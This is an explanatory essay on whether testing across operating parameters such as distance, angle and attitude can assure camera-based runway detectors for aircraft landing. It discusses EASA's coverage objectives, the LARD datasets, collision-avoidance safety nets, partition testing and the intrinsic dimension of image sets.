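# Whether testing across environment parameters can assure vision systems that work on images

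## What parameter coverage means for an aircraft camera

Parameter coverage measures how thoroughly a test set samples the conditions in which a machine learning system has to work. An engineer describes those conditions with a few measurable quantities, such as distance, angle or visibility, divides the range of each into intervals, and counts how many combinations of intervals contain at least one test case. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, includes counts of this kind in its 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which sets out the evidence it expects to ask for before approving a learned component for aviation.

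When a system reads six numbers from six instruments, those numbers both describe the conditions and serve as the inputs, so testing across the conditions also tests across the inputs. A neural network that processes camera images receives millions of pixel values, while distance, angle and visibility describe only the scene that produced them. A test set can therefore cover every combination of these parameters and still contain only a tiny fraction of the images the network could receive. How much this matters depends on what one counts and on which features of an image the chosen parameters determine.

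### The landing task and its six parameters

Airliners can already land automatically, but the equipment is expensive to install and maintain, and it reduces the number of landings an airport can handle in an hour, so crews use it only in bad weather. In good visibility, a pilot still has to see the runway at a specified distance. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025), in *LARD*, give these reasons for interest in landing by camera, and add that a pilot flying alone might not manage every task of the final phase. In a vision-based landing function, a camera on the aircraft takes a picture, a neural network locates the runway in it, and further software can then calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway.

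LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is an open dataset for the middle step. A team from Airbus, the engineering firm Scalian and two French research institutes, ONERA and IRT Saint Exupéry, built it mostly from synthetic images, with a small number of frames from real landings. They mark each runway by the pixel coordinates of its four corners, so the correct answer for any image is a list of eight numbers.

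Before anyone can test such a network, someone has to state the conditions under which it must perform as designed. These conditions are the operational design domain (ODD) of the machine learning component. EASA distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain of the larger system, which manufacturers already describe, though less formally. The ODD adds the detail that the component's designers need, and they use it to decide which data to collect and what to monitor in service. An operating parameter is a measurable quantity in the ODD.

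Ducoffe and colleagues describe the geometry of a landing with six operating parameters. Three give the aircraft's position relative to the aiming point, which is the spot the aircraft flies toward, 300 metres beyond the start of the runway. The other three give the aircraft's orientation. The last column of the table is for the running example below, which divides each range into ten equal intervals.

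| Operating parameter | What it measures | Range in LARD | One interval of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | Distance to the aiming point, along the centreline | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | 0.292 nautical miles (about 540 m) |
| Vertical path angle | Steepness of the line from aircraft to aiming point | 2.2° to 3.8° downward | 0.16° |
| Lateral path angle | Sideways offset from the centreline, as an angle at the aiming point | −4° to 4° | 0.8° |
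| Yaw | Heading of the nose relative to the runway | −10° to 10° | 2° |
| Pitch | Tilt of the nose relative to the horizontal | −8° to 0° | 0.8° |
| Roll | Bank of the wings | −10° to 10° | 2° |

An aircraft three nautical miles out, on the centreline and on a 3° path, is about 5.6 kilometres from the aiming point and 290 metres up. If its yaw, pitch and roll are also specified, perspective geometry determines where each corner of a known runway appears in the image. Roll rotates the runway in the frame, yaw shifts it sideways, and distance changes its size. The LARD image generator uses this geometry to label its synthetic images automatically.

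So for a given runway and camera, the six parameters determine the right answer but not the whole image. A synthetic LARD image measures 2,448 by 2,648 pixels, which comes to about 19.4 million numbers with three colour values per pixel. Most of these numbers depend on the ground around the runway, the buildings, the season, the light and the state of the paint, so two images with the same six parameter values can differ in nearly every pixel.

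Ducoffe and colleagues exclude part of this variety. Their main task admits only clear daylight without clouds or precipitation, a runway wholly in view, and airports whose runways have the standard pattern of stripes at the threshold. These restrictions are part of the domain, as are the six ranges. A condition held constant needs no intervals, but the restriction to clear weather means that nobody may use the component in fog. They leave the surroundings unrestricted and vary them by choosing different airports. The training images show 32 runways at 16 airports, and the synthetic test images show 79 runways at 40 airports. No parameter records how the airports differ.

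### Three strengths of coverage

Dividing each of the six parameter ranges into ten intervals creates 10⁶, or one million, cells. Each cell combines one interval from every range. For example, one cell contains all approaches between 1.25 and 1.54 nautical miles out, with a roll between 0° and 2° and each of the other four parameters within a particular interval.

The weakest coverage criterion requires every interval of every parameter to occur somewhere in the test set. Ten images can meet it, because each image covers one interval of each of the six parameters. The first image has the lowest interval of every parameter, the second has the next one up, and so on to the tenth. These images lie along one diagonal of the domain, so the farthest distance occurs only with the highest roll, never with level wings.

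Pair coverage closes that gap by requiring that, for any two parameters, every combination of their intervals occurs in some image. Six parameters form 15 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 1,500 in total. Each image supplies 15 combinations, one for each pair, so a test set needs at least 100 images to cover them all, and 100 are enough only if no combination repeats.

A simple method shows that 121 images are always enough. It treats each parameter as having eleven intervals, numbered 0 to 10, which is one more than there really are. For every *a* and *b* from 0 to 10, it makes one image whose six parameters are in intervals *a*, *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b* and so on up to *a* + 5*b*, starting again from 0 after 10. Because 11 is prime, these images cover all 121 combinations of intervals for any two parameters. Where an image uses the imaginary eleventh interval, any real one can replace it.

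The strongest demand is an image in every cell.

| Strength | What must occur in at least one test image | Items to cover | Fewest images | Cells reached by that many images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | Each interval of each parameter | 60 | 10 | 0.001% |
| Pairs | Each combination of intervals of two parameters | 1,500 | Between 100 and 121 | about 0.01% |
| Cells | Each combination of intervals of all six | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

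Parameter coverage is the share of required items, whether cells or pairs, that contain at least one test image. A report of "100% coverage" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which row of the table it refers to. For example, a detector might fail only when the aircraft is far out, well to one side and steeply banked at the same time. A set of 121 images that covers every pair includes at most 121 of the 1,000 combinations of intervals for these three parameters, so it will probably miss the failure.

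As parameters are added, the number of images needed to fill every cell also grows much faster than the number needed to meet the weaker demands. If the example gains two parameters, visibility and the height of the sun, with ten intervals each, the number of cells rises from one million to 100 million. The number of pair combinations rises only to 2,800, and the 121-image recipe still covers them. Anyone who adds parameters to describe the images better soon has to give up on filling every cell.

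LARD's 14,433 training images could occupy at most 1.4% of the million cells, and its 2,315 test images at most 0.23%. The true shares are probably lower, because Ducoffe and colleagues generated approaches by adding Gaussian noise to the centre of each range, which leaves few images in the outer intervals.

Not every cell needs an image, either. Taken literally, the shortest distance in LARD puts the aircraft 148 metres before a point that lies 300 metres past the start of the runway. The near corners are then already behind the camera, although the task requires the whole runway to be in view. EASA accepts that the permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another, so an applicant should count only the cells that the domain requires. The running example leaves out this adjustment and keeps the round figure of a million cells.

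### Completeness and representativeness

A dataset is complete when it covers every required part of the ODD. It is representative when its images follow the distribution of conditions the aircraft will meet in operation. A dataset can have either property without the other.

A test set of one million images, with exactly one in each cell, is complete at the strongest level in the table. But it represents real flying poorly, because a fifth of its images show a roll of more than 8° to one side or the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that only one image in a thousand from real approaches shows that much roll, and that the detector errs on 5% of those images and 0.1% of the rest. Its error rate would be 1.08% on the complete test set but about 0.105% in operation, roughly a tenth as high. If the detector were instead weakest on ordinary approaches, the same test set would understate its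 error rate in operation.

A random sample of one million images from the cameras of aircraft in service is representative, and the detector's error rate on it is a fair estimate of the rate in operation, as long as operations stay the same. But a combination of conditions that occurs once in ten million images has about a 90% chance of being absent from the sample, and the test then gives no direct information about how the detector performs under it. This is a problem for a safety case because rare combinations, such as a late correction in a crosswind, are often the ones in which a pilot most needs the instrument to be right.

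Adding more images fixes neither defect. Ducoffe and colleagues chose a few hundred training images per runway because thousands would have been too similar and might have led the network to overfit, while a few dozen would have missed the edge cases. A cell with fifty near-copies of one picture counts as covered, and a measure that counts images would count it fifty times.

### What the European regulator asks for

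The EASA concept paper consists of objectives, which state what an applicant for approval should achieve, and "anticipated means of compliance", which describe how an applicant might achieve them. Neither is binding. Coverage appears in three relevant places.

Objective DM-07 concerns the quality of the data. To assess the data's completeness, EASA suggests dividing the input space into hypercubes whose sides are the operating parameters, and counting the data points in each. These hypercubes are the cells of the running example. The number of subdivisions follows from the "granularity required" for each parameter, but EASA gives no figure for it. Measured coverage depends heavily on this choice. With five intervals per parameter, the example has 15,625 cells, and a test set with one image in each has full coverage. Halving every interval produces a million cells and reduces coverage to 1.6%,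 even though the network and the test images are the same.

EASA does not present the count as sufficient. Drawing on its research project MLEAP, it says applicants must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and usually a great deal of expert judgement. One alternative it describes is to plot the data along the two or three directions in which they vary most and look for empty regions.

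Under Objective DM-08, the applicant should check, once verification is far enough along, that the test set covers the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". On the strictest reading, the running example would need a million images. An applicant could argue that the "necessary" level requires fewer, and EASA gives no number for it.

Objective LM-16 covers the behaviour of the trained network rather than the data. EASA asks for an evaluation of performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", and asks for the same evaluation of the finished component as implemented. In software testing, this phrase ordinarily refers to the middle row of the table, which is 1,500 combinations in the example. A lenient reader could take it to mean only that the applicant should examine the 15 pairs of parameters one after another, which is a much weaker requirement.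 *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA more broadly for not specifying the tools and processes developers should use to meet its objectives.

In its concept paper, EASA recommends standard statistical tests to check whether parameters such as altitude or time of day, and simple image features such as brightness, follow the right distribution. But it warns that considering only such parameters "might be too shallow" for high-dimensional inputs such as images, because nobody can codify every possible background. It suggests adding methods that work on the images themselves, including a function that estimates the probability that a dataset came from the intended distribution.

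The regulator gives this caveat when discussing representativeness, not hypercubes, but the reason for it applies to both. If nobody can list the possible backgrounds, they cannot form a side of a hypercube, and counting filled hypercubes cannot show which backgrounds are missing. The regulator has therefore accepted the premise of the objection to parameter coverage, but not that the method is useless. It also asks applicants to test how stable the network's output is under sensor noise and similar disturbances, and how the network performs on inputs from outside the domain and on adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to make it fail.

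### The state of the rules in 2026

EASA began to turn this guidance into rules in November 2025, when it released draft rules for comment in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The notice contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and material on how to comply with them. EASA presents the proposal as aviation's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It is the first of two stages, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025).

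EASA's summary of the proposal's data requirements leans toward representativeness. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an undated trade article, the agency says that organisations will have to define an operational domain for each AI system, and that their training, validation and test data must "accurately represent the conditions under which the system will operate". EASA also mentions traceability and independence between datasets. The summary does not include a strength of coverage, so for a runway detector the hypercubes and pairs of parameters remain ideas from the concept paper.

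The comment period ran from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026, according to EASA's consultation list. The proposal had not become law by 10 September, when Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that EASA had yet to respond to the comments. Ryan also reported that the second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation, was still to come. The second proposal matters more to the maker of a runway detector than the first, because EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking task list the certification specifications for aircraft among the texts to be amended.

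EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be absent during the operation, and to more techniques, such as reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) still called it a proposed issue in a paper for a September aviation meeting in Kuala Lumpur.

A joint group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324. In 2024 EASA described the standard as in development and planned to complete its own means of compliance partly based on the group's progress.

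Until the rules arrive, a company that wants approval for a camera-based landing aid must agree with EASA on the evidence for each project. EASA can bring the concept paper into a project through a document called a Certification Review Item. Under the 2024 issue of the paper, EASA will not at first accept learned components that contain items at the two highest assurance levels for airborne equipment, which are for functions whose failure would have the most serious consequences.

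## The objection that one tested image stands for a whole cell

Suppose a company brings EASA a runway detector and a test set with one image in each of the million cells, and the detector locates the runway correctly in every image. The objection to parameter coverage is that this result does not show that the detector works throughout its domain. The argument has four premises:

1. The network computes its output from pixel values alone and never receives the operating parameters.
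2. Very many different images share the same parameter values.
3. A cell counts as covered once the test set contains one image from it.
4. The network can be right on some images of a cell and wrong on others.

If all four hold, a network can pass a test with full coverage and still fail on images in the covered domain, so full coverage does not show that the network behaves correctly there.

### Logic, convention and fact

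The final step is logically valid. The premises allow the network to pass the test on one image of a cell and fail on another. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny a premise or add an assumption.

The first premise is true by design, because the picture is the detector's only input. The third is a convention. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, note the same weakness in a measure that counts combinations of scene labels, since a single data point can satisfy it for a critical scenario. In one of their case studies, railway images covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but the network that marked the track and its surroundings scored only 57.68% for overlap with the correct regions. A regulator could ask for fifty images per cell instead, but the argument would still work because each cell would still contain untested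 images.

The second premise holds for two reasons. The first is that each cell covers a range of parameter values, so the images in it vary. In a picture 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, a change in yaw across a 2° interval moves the runway sideways by about 31 pixels, while a runway 45 metres wide, seen from 5.5 kilometres, is only about 7 pixels across. Narrower intervals would reduce this variation. The second reason is that surroundings and light also vary, and narrower intervals would not reduce that variation because none of the six parameters covers it.

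*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the LARD dataset, in which one file specifies the aircraft's position and orientation, the runway, the date and the time. Five image sources draw the scene from that file: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator. One set of parameter values therefore yields up to five images, which differ in texture, lighting and surroundings.

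The same dataset supports the fourth premise, which is a factual claim about trained networks. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors that differed only in their training images. The detector trained only on X-Plane pictures did well on X-Plane test images and poorly on those from the other four sources, although the approaches came from the same files. A count of cells would not have distinguished the five versions of an approach. This case is extreme, since a manufacturer is unlikely to train on one simulator alone, and the detector trained on all five sources had the best average score. It shows that correctness can depend on things the six parameters leave out, but not how often this happens in a carefully trained detector.

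### The assumption that would close the gap

Software testers knew about this gap long before they tested neural networks. In partition testing, a tester divides the possible inputs into classes and tries one or a few from each. The method assumes that the program behaves uniformly within a class, which *Testing data types implementations from algebraic specifications* (2008) calls a uniformity hypothesis. According to the paper, such hypotheses express the gap between passing a test strategy and being correct. For the runway detector, the hypothesis amounts to denying the fourth premise for all million cells.

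With ordinary code, a tester can read the program and draw the classes where its behaviour changes. Even so, Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition testing does not inspire confidence*, concluded from theoretical models that partition testing, as usually practised, has little value for gaining the confidence an applicant for approval wants from successful tests. They found it more useful when the classes are narrow and built around expected failures. The cells of the running example are instead equal slices of distance and angle, which an engineer can draw without knowing where the detector might fail.

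Some researchers have tried to define the classes by the network's internal behaviour instead. *DeepTest* (2017), a testing tool for self-driving cars, groups inputs by the share of artificial neurons they activate. This grouping still relies on the assumption that the network behaves similarly for all inputs in a group.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, weakens the hypothesis to fit machine learning. A tester should keep dividing the domain until the failure rate is likely to be equal across samples from the same class. Wiesbrock concedes that doing this systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources, and recommends making the model as fine as possible. Even with such a division, one passed test would not show that a detector works throughout a cell. A detector that fails on 5% of a cell's images, evenly spread, passes a single random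 test 95% of the time.

### How many images there could be

Critics can make the mismatch between cells and inputs look overwhelming by counting possible images. A LARD 2.0 image has 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with three eight-bit colour values each, or 25,165,824 bits in total. That allows 2 to the power of 25,165,824 possible images, or about 10 to the power of 7,575,668, compared with one million cells.

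The objection does not depend on this number. Most of these pixel arrays belong to no cell because they don't show a runway. They would look like static, as *SINVAD* (2020) observes of small greyscale pictures, and a working camera would never produce them.

The objection holds even if each cell contains only two images. Testing one image per cell would then leave half of all images untested, and the network could fail on any of those. With 1,000 images per cell, 99.9% are untested, and a larger number can raise that share by at most 0.1 percentage points. The seven-million-digit figure therefore adds little to the objection. Showing that the true number of images is vastly smaller would also do little to answer it, unless we can infer something about the network's output on the other images in a cell from its output on one.

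### When the parameters are the whole input

Parameter coverage is much easier to justify when the network reads a few numbers instead of an image. VerticalCAS, an open-source prototype of a collision avoidance system, advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The five values it takes as input also describe its ODD. Two encounters with identical values are the same input and produce the same advisory, so a cell contains more than one input only because it covers a range of values.

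Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, measured coverage for this system in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They divided each value into intervals, then reduced two of the values to one interval each.

| Input | Range | Intervals at first | Intervals after the first cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
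| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine possible advisories | 9 | 1 |
| **Cells** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

This first cut removes 99.7% of the cells, and it depends on choices of scope. Stefani and colleagues merged the previous advisories because that input is meant to keep the advice from flipping back and forth and does not describe the geometry of the encounter. They merged the intruder's vertical rates because the intruder flies level in all their scenarios.

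But both values are still inputs to the system. In the open-source design, each previous advisory has its own neural network, so a single data point in one of the 192,000 cells tests only one of the nine networks. Merging the cells recreates the camera's problem on a small scale, because situations that the system handles differently now share a cell.

The second cut, from 192,000 cells to 76,416, mainly removes cells where a conflict is physically impossible. Stefani and colleagues set the threshold for a conflict at 100 feet of vertical separation. The pilot's aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. With six seconds left, it can close a gap of 320 feet, so the cut removes cells where the intruder is more than 420 feet above or below. With 26 seconds or more left, every altitude in the range remains relevant.

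Even this limit depends partly on which intruder movements are in scope. If the intruder could also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the closing speed would double, and the whole altitude range would be relevant from about 13 seconds.

The second cut also removes encounters in which the two aircraft are already moving apart. Stefani and colleagues maintain that their reductions discard no safety-relevant combination, but the physical justification is weaker for this rule than for the altitude limit. The altitude limit allows for the aircraft's fastest possible climb or descent. The rule about diverging aircraft assumes that the current vertical rate will continue, although the advisory under test may change it. A wrong advisory could turn a diverging aircraft back toward the intruder.

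Existing simulation data filled 2,001 of the 76,416 remaining cells, or 2.62%. The data had 1.97 million rows, but the team had not designed the simulations for coverage, and the rows fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells that existed before the second cut. The data could cover at most about 0.1% of the original 55,296,000 cells because the intruder always flew level.

The list of empty cells matters more than the low figure, because engineers can turn each empty cell into a new simulated encounter, run it and count again. Filling the remaining 74,415 cells is realistic. It would also mean more here than for a camera, because these inputs have no unrecorded background, so narrowing the cells would steadily reduce the differences between the inputs in each one.

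### Checking every point on a grid

For collision avoidance, engineers can check every input on a finite list instead of sampling. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart, which advises left or right turns.

Both are simplified versions of ACAS X, a planned successor to today's collision avoidance equipment. Its logic is a table that scores every advisory in every situation. Even a heavily reduced table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. Small neural networks can approximate the table in far less space, but they get some entries wrong.

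A safety net corrects those entries. Engineers run the networks on every grid point, meaning every combination of input values taken from a fixed list for each input. They compare each advisory with the original table and store the right answer wherever a network errs. In flight, the software checks this list of exceptions for the current situation and uses the network only if it finds no match.

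| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 9 | 40 |
| Grid points per network | 4,053,465 | 53,792 |
| Points on which the networks are right | 97.77% | 99.65% |
| Exceptions to store, in all | about 810,000 | about 7,500 |
| Memory for networks and exceptions | about 223 MB | about 5 MB |

The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues train and test the networks on the same points, because a network that only has to reproduce a finite list doesn't have to generalise to unseen cases.

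This is possible because the list of inputs is short enough to work through and the table supplies the right answer for each. Synthetic runway images also come with right answers, because geometry determines their labels, but there are far too many possible images to test them all. Even if each colour value could only be on or off, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would have about 10 to the power of 946,958 versions.

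A grid also leaves gaps between its points. An intruder can approach from any direction, but the horizontal grid has only 41 values for its bearing, or one every 9° on average. Christensen and colleagues handle this by having the software round the actual situation to the nearest grid point before it looks anything up. They have therefore checked every advisory the software can issue, but possibly for a slightly different encounter.

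The more abruptly the correct advisory changes, the less likely the advice is to still be right a few degrees away. Where the table switches from a left turn to a right turn, rounding can put the aircraft on the wrong side of the boundary. The original systems interpolate between the scores of neighbouring points instead of rounding. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for continuous ranges to future work. Developers of an earlier safety net had proved agreement over whole boxes of the input space, but only for a restricted set of encounters.

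### Why a passed test can miss a fault

Stefani and colleagues call coverage "necessary but not sufficient", because a single scenario fills a cell and a filled cell shows only that someone tested the region. So they do not claim that filling all 76,416 cells would show VerticalCAS to be safe. They support the point with a model from conventional software engineering. *PIE* (Voas, 1992) developed that model into a method for estimating how a piece of code affects a program's behaviour.

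A fault in a program produces a wrong output only if three things happen in sequence. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, state them as necessary and sufficient conditions:

1. **Execution:** the input causes the program to run the faulty code.
2. **Infection:** the faulty code leaves a wrong value in the program's memory.
3. **Propagation:** the wrong value changes the output.

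A small example shows how each condition can fail. Suppose a program should square a number and report whether the result exceeds 100, but the programmer has written "multiply by two" instead of "square". Every input runs the faulty line. An input of 2 gives 4 either way, so there is no infection. An input of 5 gives 10 instead of 25, and an input of 60 gives 120 instead of 3,600, but the output is still right because each wrong result is on the same side of 100 as the correct one. Among the whole numbers from 0 to 100, only those from 11 to 50 reveal the fault, so a tester who tries one at random finds it about 40% of the time.

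The PIE method estimates the three probabilities by experiment. Engineers count how often random inputs reach a piece of code, alter the code to see how often the stored values change, and then insert wrong values to see how often the output changes. A low estimate marks a place where a fault could survive testing.

Stefani and colleagues point out that covering a cell meets only the first condition. The comparison is looser for a neural network, which has no single faulty line of code and puts every image through largely the same arithmetic. But a weakness can stay hidden in much the same way. For example, a runway detector might tend to mistake taxiways for runways. A test image with no taxiway does not trigger this weakness. An image with a faint taxiway beside a bright runway may trigger it inside the network without changing the four runway corners in the output. The detector passes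 on both images, and their cells count as covered.

Voas and Miller's research suggested that faults are more likely to escape random testing when a module has many more possible inputs than possible outputs, because different internal values then often lead to the same result. A runway detector is such a module, since it turns millions of pixel values into eight numbers. For such modules, Voas and Miller recommend small, simple code and methods other than random testing, such as proofs of correctness and, where possible, exhaustive testing. The collision avoidance networks are small enough to check exhaustively on a grid, but a camera network is not.

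## Which images have to be covered

One reply to the objection is that it concerns the wrong inputs. A runway detector doesn't have to work on most pixel arrays, because no camera delivers them. It has to work on the camera image set, which is the set of images that the installed camera could deliver within the ODD. In the running example, this set contains every view of every permitted runway from every permitted position, in any light or season the ODD allows, with the sensor's noise. It excludes static and pictures that an attacker has altered digitally after the camera took them.

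A smaller set of images does not by itself answer the objection to parameter coverage, which holds even for a cell of two images. It helps only if testers can sample the set densely enough that every image the camera might deliver resembles one they have tested. That depends mainly on how many ways the images vary.

### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of images is the number of independent directions in which they vary locally. If the camera adds no noise and a single runway always has the same light, surroundings and paint, only the six operating parameters can change the picture. The possible images then form a set of at most six dimensions, although each image has 3,145,728 colour values. A moving sun adds two dimensions, its height and its compass direction. A second runway adds a second set of images but no new dimension.

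Nobody can list the directions like this for photographs collected from the world, so researchers estimate the number of directions from distances between images. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) explains that the usual estimators assume the number of images within a small distance *r* of a given image grows in proportion to *r* to the power *d*, where *d* is the intrinsic dimension. Doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by 4 when *d* is 2, by 64 when *d* is 6, and by about a billion when *d* is 30. In high dimensions, an image's nearest neighbours are therefore all at nearly the same distance.

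Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used this effect to measure well-known image datasets. If T₁ to Tₖ are the distances from one image to its *k* nearest neighbours, the estimate at that image is

*d* ≈ (*k* − 1) / [log(Tₖ/T₁) + log(Tₖ/T₂) + … + log(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)]

Neighbours at distances 10, 11 and 12 give an estimate of about 7.4. To get a figure for the dataset, we average the inverses of these estimates over all images and invert the result. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 colour values each, Pope and colleagues obtained between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours they used.

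Pope and colleagues checked the method on artificial pictures of basenji dogs. The program that drew the pictures took 128 input numbers. They varied ten of these and set the rest to zero, and the estimates settled near ten. But the method assumes that images are spread evenly within small neighbourhoods, and they do not know whether that is true of natural images.

The true figures may be higher. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) tests several estimators on spheres of known dimension. The formula above gave estimates that were too low, and the error grew with the dimension, while the paper's own estimator gave the right values. That estimator also came close to the accepted value of 3 for a set of 698 pictures of a sculpted face that differed only in pose and lighting.

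Noise can raise the estimated dimension. When Ong and colleagues added a little random noise to points on a six-dimensional sphere, their estimate rose from 6.1 to 8.5, and the other methods had similar trouble. A real sensor adds some noise to every pixel, so the camera image set strictly has about as many dimensions as there are colour values. A low intrinsic dimension describes only the variation larger than the noise. Anyone who relies on it also has to show that ordinary sensor noise doesn't change the detector's output, which is one of the stability tests EASA already asks for.

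### How many images would be enough

Suppose images vary in *d* directions, each of length 1, and testers divide each direction into intervals of length *r*. They then have (1/*r*)^*d* boxes to fill. With six directions and intervals of a tenth, that is 10⁶ boxes, the same number as in the running example. If the six operating parameters were the only things that changed the picture, filling the cells would also cover the set of camera images at that spacing.

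With 30 dimensions, the count is 10³⁰. The reply reduces the number of images from one with more than seven million digits to one with 31, but that is still too many to test. A computer that tested a million images per second would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ years, or roughly two million times the age of the universe.

| Images | Colour or grey values per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Boxes at a tenth of each range |
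|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 to 13 | 10⁷ to 10¹³ |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 13 to 26 | 10¹³ to 10²⁶ |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 26 to 43 | 10²⁶ to 10⁴³ |

The estimates in the table come from Pope and colleagues. Their uncertainty matters a great deal because each additional dimension multiplies the number of images required by ten. None of these datasets consists of runway approaches. Those may vary less than ImageNet's mixture of animals, vehicles and furniture, but even twelve dimensions would require a trillion images.

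Images in the same filled box can also be farther apart as dimensions are added. A box with sides of 0.1 has a diagonal of about 0.24 in six dimensions and 0.55 in thirty. In thirty dimensions, two images in the same box can be more than half a range apart, even though they differ by at most a tenth of the range in each dimension.

Neural networks nevertheless learn from far fewer images than these counts suggest. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers on artificial dog pictures and found that pictures with more intrinsic dimensions required more training images for the same error rate. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels on a side made little difference. This supports the reply insofar as pixel count is a poor measure of how hard a task is. It also shows that a network can do well on average between widely spaced samples. A test that assumes nothing about the network's behavior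 between samples still needs a dense covering.

### Inside or outside the training data

A more modest aim than a dense covering is for new images to lie between known ones. The convex hull of a dataset is the set of all weighted averages of its points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Many researchers had supposed that neural networks work well because new images fall inside the hull of the training images, where the network only has to interpolate.

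Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of earlier points in more than about 100 dimensions. They start from a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball of *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of *N* earlier points if *N* is below 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, and inside if *N* is above it. For 100 dimensions, this threshold is about 11 trillion points. It is so high because volume in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes. The outermost 5% of a ball's radius contains 26% of its volume in six dimensions and 79% in thirty.

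New points can fall outside the convex hull of the data even when the data have a low intrinsic dimension. Points on a circle vary in only one direction, but a new point on the circle always lies outside the polygon formed by the others, however many there are. The chance of landing inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, which for a curved set can be far larger than the intrinsic dimension. Balestriero and colleagues found that dimension had the same effect in the internal representation of a trained network. With a million ImageNet training images, 90% of test images fell inside the hull when it was computed from ten of the representation's 512 numbers, 26% with twenty and 1% with thirty.

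Almost every flight would violate a requirement that operational images fall inside the hull of the training images. But Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a bad indicator of performance, because networks do well on images outside it. The hull of a set of runway pictures also contains images that no camera would take. For example, averaging two pictures with the runway in different places produces an image with two faint runways.

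Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, defends interpolation by testing for it in a smaller space. The study's networks classified handwritten digits or small photographs, and each had 128 numbers in its last hidden layer. A second network compressed these numbers, and four or eight were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In this compressed space, nearly all test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

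Balestriero and colleagues had already given a reason to distrust such results. They used eight common methods to compress the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions. Each corner lies outside the hull of the others, but after compression many appeared to lie inside. Bonnasse-Gahot's method at least preserves what the classifier needs, but whether a point lies inside the hull still depends on the compression.

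Bonnasse-Gahot's other finding, which is more relevant to testing, is that a test image's distance to the nearest training image predicted errors much better than whether it fell inside the hull. The comparison used a 16-dimensional version of the space, where about half the test images fell inside. Images inside the hull but far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified, while those just outside but close to a training image were usually classified correctly.

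The three common ways to draw a dataset's boundary are a hull, spheres around its points, and an estimate of the points' density. An example with one parameter shows how they differ. Suppose the training images show approaches with lateral path angles from −4° to −2° and from 2° to 4°, but none in between.

| Measure | What counts as covered | Is an approach on the centreline covered? | Weakness |
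|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Any weighted average of training points | Yes | Overlooks gaps, and excludes most new images in high dimensions |
| Spheres | Anything within a chosen distance of a training point | No, if the distance is below 2° | Someone must choose the distance and how to measure it |
| Density estimate | Anything a fitted probability model rates as likely enough | No, unless the model smooths over the gap | Rare but permitted conditions may count as uncovered |

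*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) includes an option to add a margin around the hull. This admits points just outside the hull but does not remove the gap. Spheres fit Bonnasse-Gahot's finding best, provided the distance reflects what the detector responds to. Distance between pixel values does not reflect this, because moving the same runway a few pixels sideways can change many pixel values.

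### Coverage in a learned representation

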